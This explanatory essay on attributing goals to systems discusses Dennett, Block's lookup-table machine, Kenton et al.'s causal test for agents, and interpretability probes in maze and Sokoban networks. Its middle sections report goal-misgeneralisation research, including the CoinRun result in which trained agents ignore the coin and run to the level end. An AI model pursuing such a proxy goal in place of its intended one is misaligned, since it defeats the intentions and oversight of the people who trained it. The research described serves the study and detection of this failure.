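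Observers on the train and on the ground do agree about whether the train is accelerating. The closest equivalent for goals is a result that holds in every frame we have good reason to use, as when both languages favour the goal-based model from the third cheese position on. We could attribute goals only in such cases, but then there would be no fact about whether a mouse we had watched with the cheese in only two positions wanted it. Dennett accepts that such facts can be missing for people who contradict or deceive themselves, and holds that when and why they are missing is itself an objective fact.

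## Does it matter how the behaviour is produced inside the system?

Two systems can have the same policy but work differently inside. If a system's goals depend only on which model best predicts its policy, two such systems must have the same goals. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine for which this conclusion seems wrong.

### A machine that looks up its replies

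Block's machine can hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in that time, and keep those in which the second person's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and record what she would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. In another version, the programmers store a single reply for each way the conversation could have gone so far.

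Block's machine replies sensibly whatever the user types, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other board. The man looks like a brilliant player, but we can't judge his own ability from his play.

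Block's subject is intelligence, but the example also works for goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha finds the questions silly and wants to go home. Her recorded replies will contain many different hints to that effect, and a model that gives her this goal will probably predict them far more compactly than a list could. We can then argue as follows:

1. If an efficient goal-based model of a system's behaviour is enough for it to have a goal, two systems with the same policy have the same goals.
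2. For an hour, the machine has the same policy as Aunt Bertha.
3. Aunt Bertha wants to go home, and the machine doesn't want anything.
4. So an efficient goal-based model is not enough.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone could say that the tape only passes on the wants of Aunt Bertha or the programmers. Block thinks their involvement isn't essential, because the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. It lacks intelligence because it only matches strings of text. A strict follower of Dennett's 1981 paper could still reject premise 3 and accept that the machine wants to go home.

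### The size of the tape

Dennett himself responded differently in 1978. He objected to an early version of Block's paper on the grounds that the machine avoids thinking only by having an impossibly large memory. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even if the machine stores only one reply for each sequence of sentences the user could type, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, because the user types 50 of the 100 sentences.

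Each further exchange multiplies the number of entries by 10¹⁵. Dennett proposed that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Stuart Shieber also thinks the size of the problem matters. His post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed replies.

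Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that Dennett's proposal makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies, which is Block's main point. The proposal may also exclude people, because their brains might only postpone the combinatorial explosion for the length of a normal life. If postponing it is enough, a smaller version of the machine with some space-saving tricks might also qualify as intelligent.

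Block also imagines a computer that works out a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The amount of calculation need not grow explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block doubts that the computer would be intelligent, but admits that he doesn't fully argue for this. When applied to goals, this example is less convincing than the tape, because the calculation would reproduce in detail whatever in that person plans their way home.

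If we accept premise 3, Block has shown that a policy isn't enough to define a goal. Dennett's objection shows why behaviour can still be good evidence about what is inside. An observer can model Block's machine briefly by describing Aunt Bertha, but the machine itself uses an enormous list of replies. Any real system that converses well for an hour is far smaller, so it must generate its replies from something much shorter than the list. This doesn't show that the shorter thing includes a goal. The argument also doesn't apply to simple systems such as the toy mouse, which could easily run on its 198-bit table because the table fits into 25 bytes of memory.

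### When two good models part

After an hour, the machine reaches the end of its tape, while Aunt Bertha can keep talking. A model of her goals and a copy of the tape predict the first hour equally well, but only the copy predicts that the machine will then fall silent. If two equally simple models agree on everything in a record, the record gives no reason to prefer either one, however long it is. Their predictions differ only when circumstances change.

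Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this situation deliberately. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

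Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: in new conditions, a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They found it in three other games as well:

| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
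| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agent in the first maze is a real example of the mouse that runs to a warm corner where the cheese happens to be. The gem experiment shows that an agent can also confuse two visual features. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to look for yellow things.

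How often an agent gets the coin can give the wrong impression of its goal. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got it in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's result may not reflect even a weak desire for coins. The study suggests that its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

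More varied training can separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. The *CoinRun* study also describes a method that corrected the agent's goal by letting it keep learning in the new levels, without giving it reward information there. These are small networks in simple games, so the results show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how common it is in larger systems.

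Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. In a small grid, they treated every accessible cell as a possible goal. One policy kept going to the place where the goal used to be. Its path took 14.1 nats to encode with a mixture of goals and 30 with a mixture of mechanical rules, so it was almost certainly an agent. Another policy had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. Its path took 72 nats with goals and 69 with rules, and the probability that it was an agent was only about 7%. The method can distinguish the two failures only after the policy has acted in the new situation.

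Rohin Shah raised this problem in an online discussion of Dennett's view. Arguments that AI systems could be dangerous make claims about what those systems will do in situations unlike any we have observed. Shah accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of how people use the concept of an agent. But he said the stance's success in familiar situations gives no reason to expect it to succeed in very different ones. We would also need evidence about, for example, how the system works inside, how past trends extend, or which patterns its training method tends to favour.

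The writer Shah was answering replied that we can require a goal-based model to predict behaviour in new situations too. Building such a model takes further assumptions about the system's inner workings, but in his view these explain why the model works and don't change what it means to be an agent. The two largely agree about what evidence is needed. CoinRun supports Shah on that point, since an observer could not have told from the training record which of the two goals to expect.

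### Changing what an action does

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast an agent with a rock in a pipe that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water, but would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees controls a heater. All winter, the rule "on below 20, off above 20" and the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees predict the same switches. Passive observation can't distinguish the rule from the goal, because turning the heater on warms the room in every observation.

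Suppose an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner. A system with the goal would switch on above 20 degrees, because switching on now cools the room. An ordinary thermostat still follows the rule, so it turns on the cooling at 18 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but it would be if it learned from experience what its switch does and adjusted its policy to suit.

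The answer changes if we include the manufacturer, who would have built the thermostat to work the other way round for an air conditioner. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Putting the coin elsewhere in training produced a different policy, so the network and its training process together adapt to what brings reward. After training, the network's policy is fixed, so if someone swapped the effects of its left and right buttons, it would probably keep pressing the same button as before.

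Unlike MEG, Kenton and colleagues' causal test can also show whether a mouse that presses a lever for cheese likes the lever for its own sake. It checks whether the mouse would still adapt to changes in how the lever works if the lever no longer affected anything else. A mouse that wanted only the cheese would stop bothering with the lever, while one that liked pressing levers would learn the new way to press it.

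To apply the test, we must be able to change the system's circumstances or know what would happen if we did. This is easy with a thermostat or a small network, but nobody can rerun a wild animal's evolution with different food. The test also doesn't exclude a lookup table. A large enough table could list a suitable policy for every way the world might respond, so it would pass even though it works like Block's machine, and we would have to look inside the system to tell the difference.

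### Looking for a goal inside

One approach is to train a second program, called a probe or classifier, to recognise goals from a system's internal states. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) took some networks trained with sparse feedback, which scores only a few outcomes, and others trained with dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness and trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. A successful classifier can identify how a network was trained, but we still need a reason to think that sparse feedback produces goals.

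Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its weights. When there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern.

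This experiment shows that it can be hard to read a task from a network's raw weights. But the weights determine everything the network does, so they must contain the information in some form. Running each network on a few examples could reveal which task it performs well. Unlike Xu and Rivera's work, the experiment also didn't include measurements of a network's activity while it was working.

The CoinRun network shows how an internal state can be both informative and misleading. It was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no detectable difference to it. This correctly suggests that the network wasn't after the coin. But the estimate was highest when the character was just to the left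 of the end wall, which misleadingly suggests that the network's goal was to reach the wall.

To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic's estimates influence the actor during training, but the actor doesn't have to follow them afterwards. So we may not be able to tell what the system will pursue even from a number designed to represent value. We also need to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

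In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the maze game and found eleven groups of units that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity of these units.

More recent studies have used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good players have to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. Using simple probes, they could read from the network's activity which way it would later push a box from a given square, and from which direction the player would step onto a square. When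 they changed that activity to represent a different route, the network often followed it.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over.

### What an internal state leaves open

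Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had only one policy to explain, and couldn't rule out an indifferent planner, one that ignores its reward function. If researchers can change a network's target without changing how it finds routes, they can watch the same planner pursue several targets. An indifferent planner is then a poor account of how the network works.

But it isn't always clear that the researchers have changed a goal. When Mini and colleagues altered the units that track the cheese, the mouse may still have wanted cheese and been wrong about where it was. Or it may have wanted to go wherever those units pointed, in which case its goal had changed. Both descriptions predict the same path. In Sokoban, the researchers changed the network's plan, but the network could still have been trying to get the boxes onto the same squares by another route.

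Looking inside the network doesn't settle the sign of a goal either. Suppose it calculates the number of steps to the cheese from each neighbouring cell and moves to the cell with the lowest number. We would normally call this number a distance that the network is trying to reduce. But someone could call it a measure of how much the network likes each cell and pair it with the reversed planner, which picks the least-liked cell. To rule this out, we need the same assumption as before, that the planner does better than chance.

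The researchers also decide what to look for. A probe for planned pushes detects them if they are there, but a powerful enough probe might compute the solution from the layout of the puzzle even if the network hadn't. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, and intervene on the network to check that it uses what the probe detects.

Even a perfect description of a system's internals might not settle what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If all the yellow things around it are cheese, we could describe its goal as finding cheese or as finding yellow things. The network that chose the yellow gem is a real example. Its internal states might show that it was looking for yellow, but we could still say that it made a mistake about lines or that it correctly pursued yellow things, depending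 on what we take its goal to be.

A system also doesn't need to store its goal explicitly. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked mice's progress towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice had learned the general structure of a task and could reach the goal without representing it. If they are right, failing to find a stored goal doesn't show that a system has no goal.

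Block's machine still differs clearly from a system that plans. In the Sokoban network, changing a few internal states can redirect a whole series of moves, whereas changing one entry on Block's tape changes one reply. If a drug made Aunt Bertha happy to stay, all her hints about going home would stop at once. To get the same result from the machine, someone would have to find and rewrite every hint on the tape.
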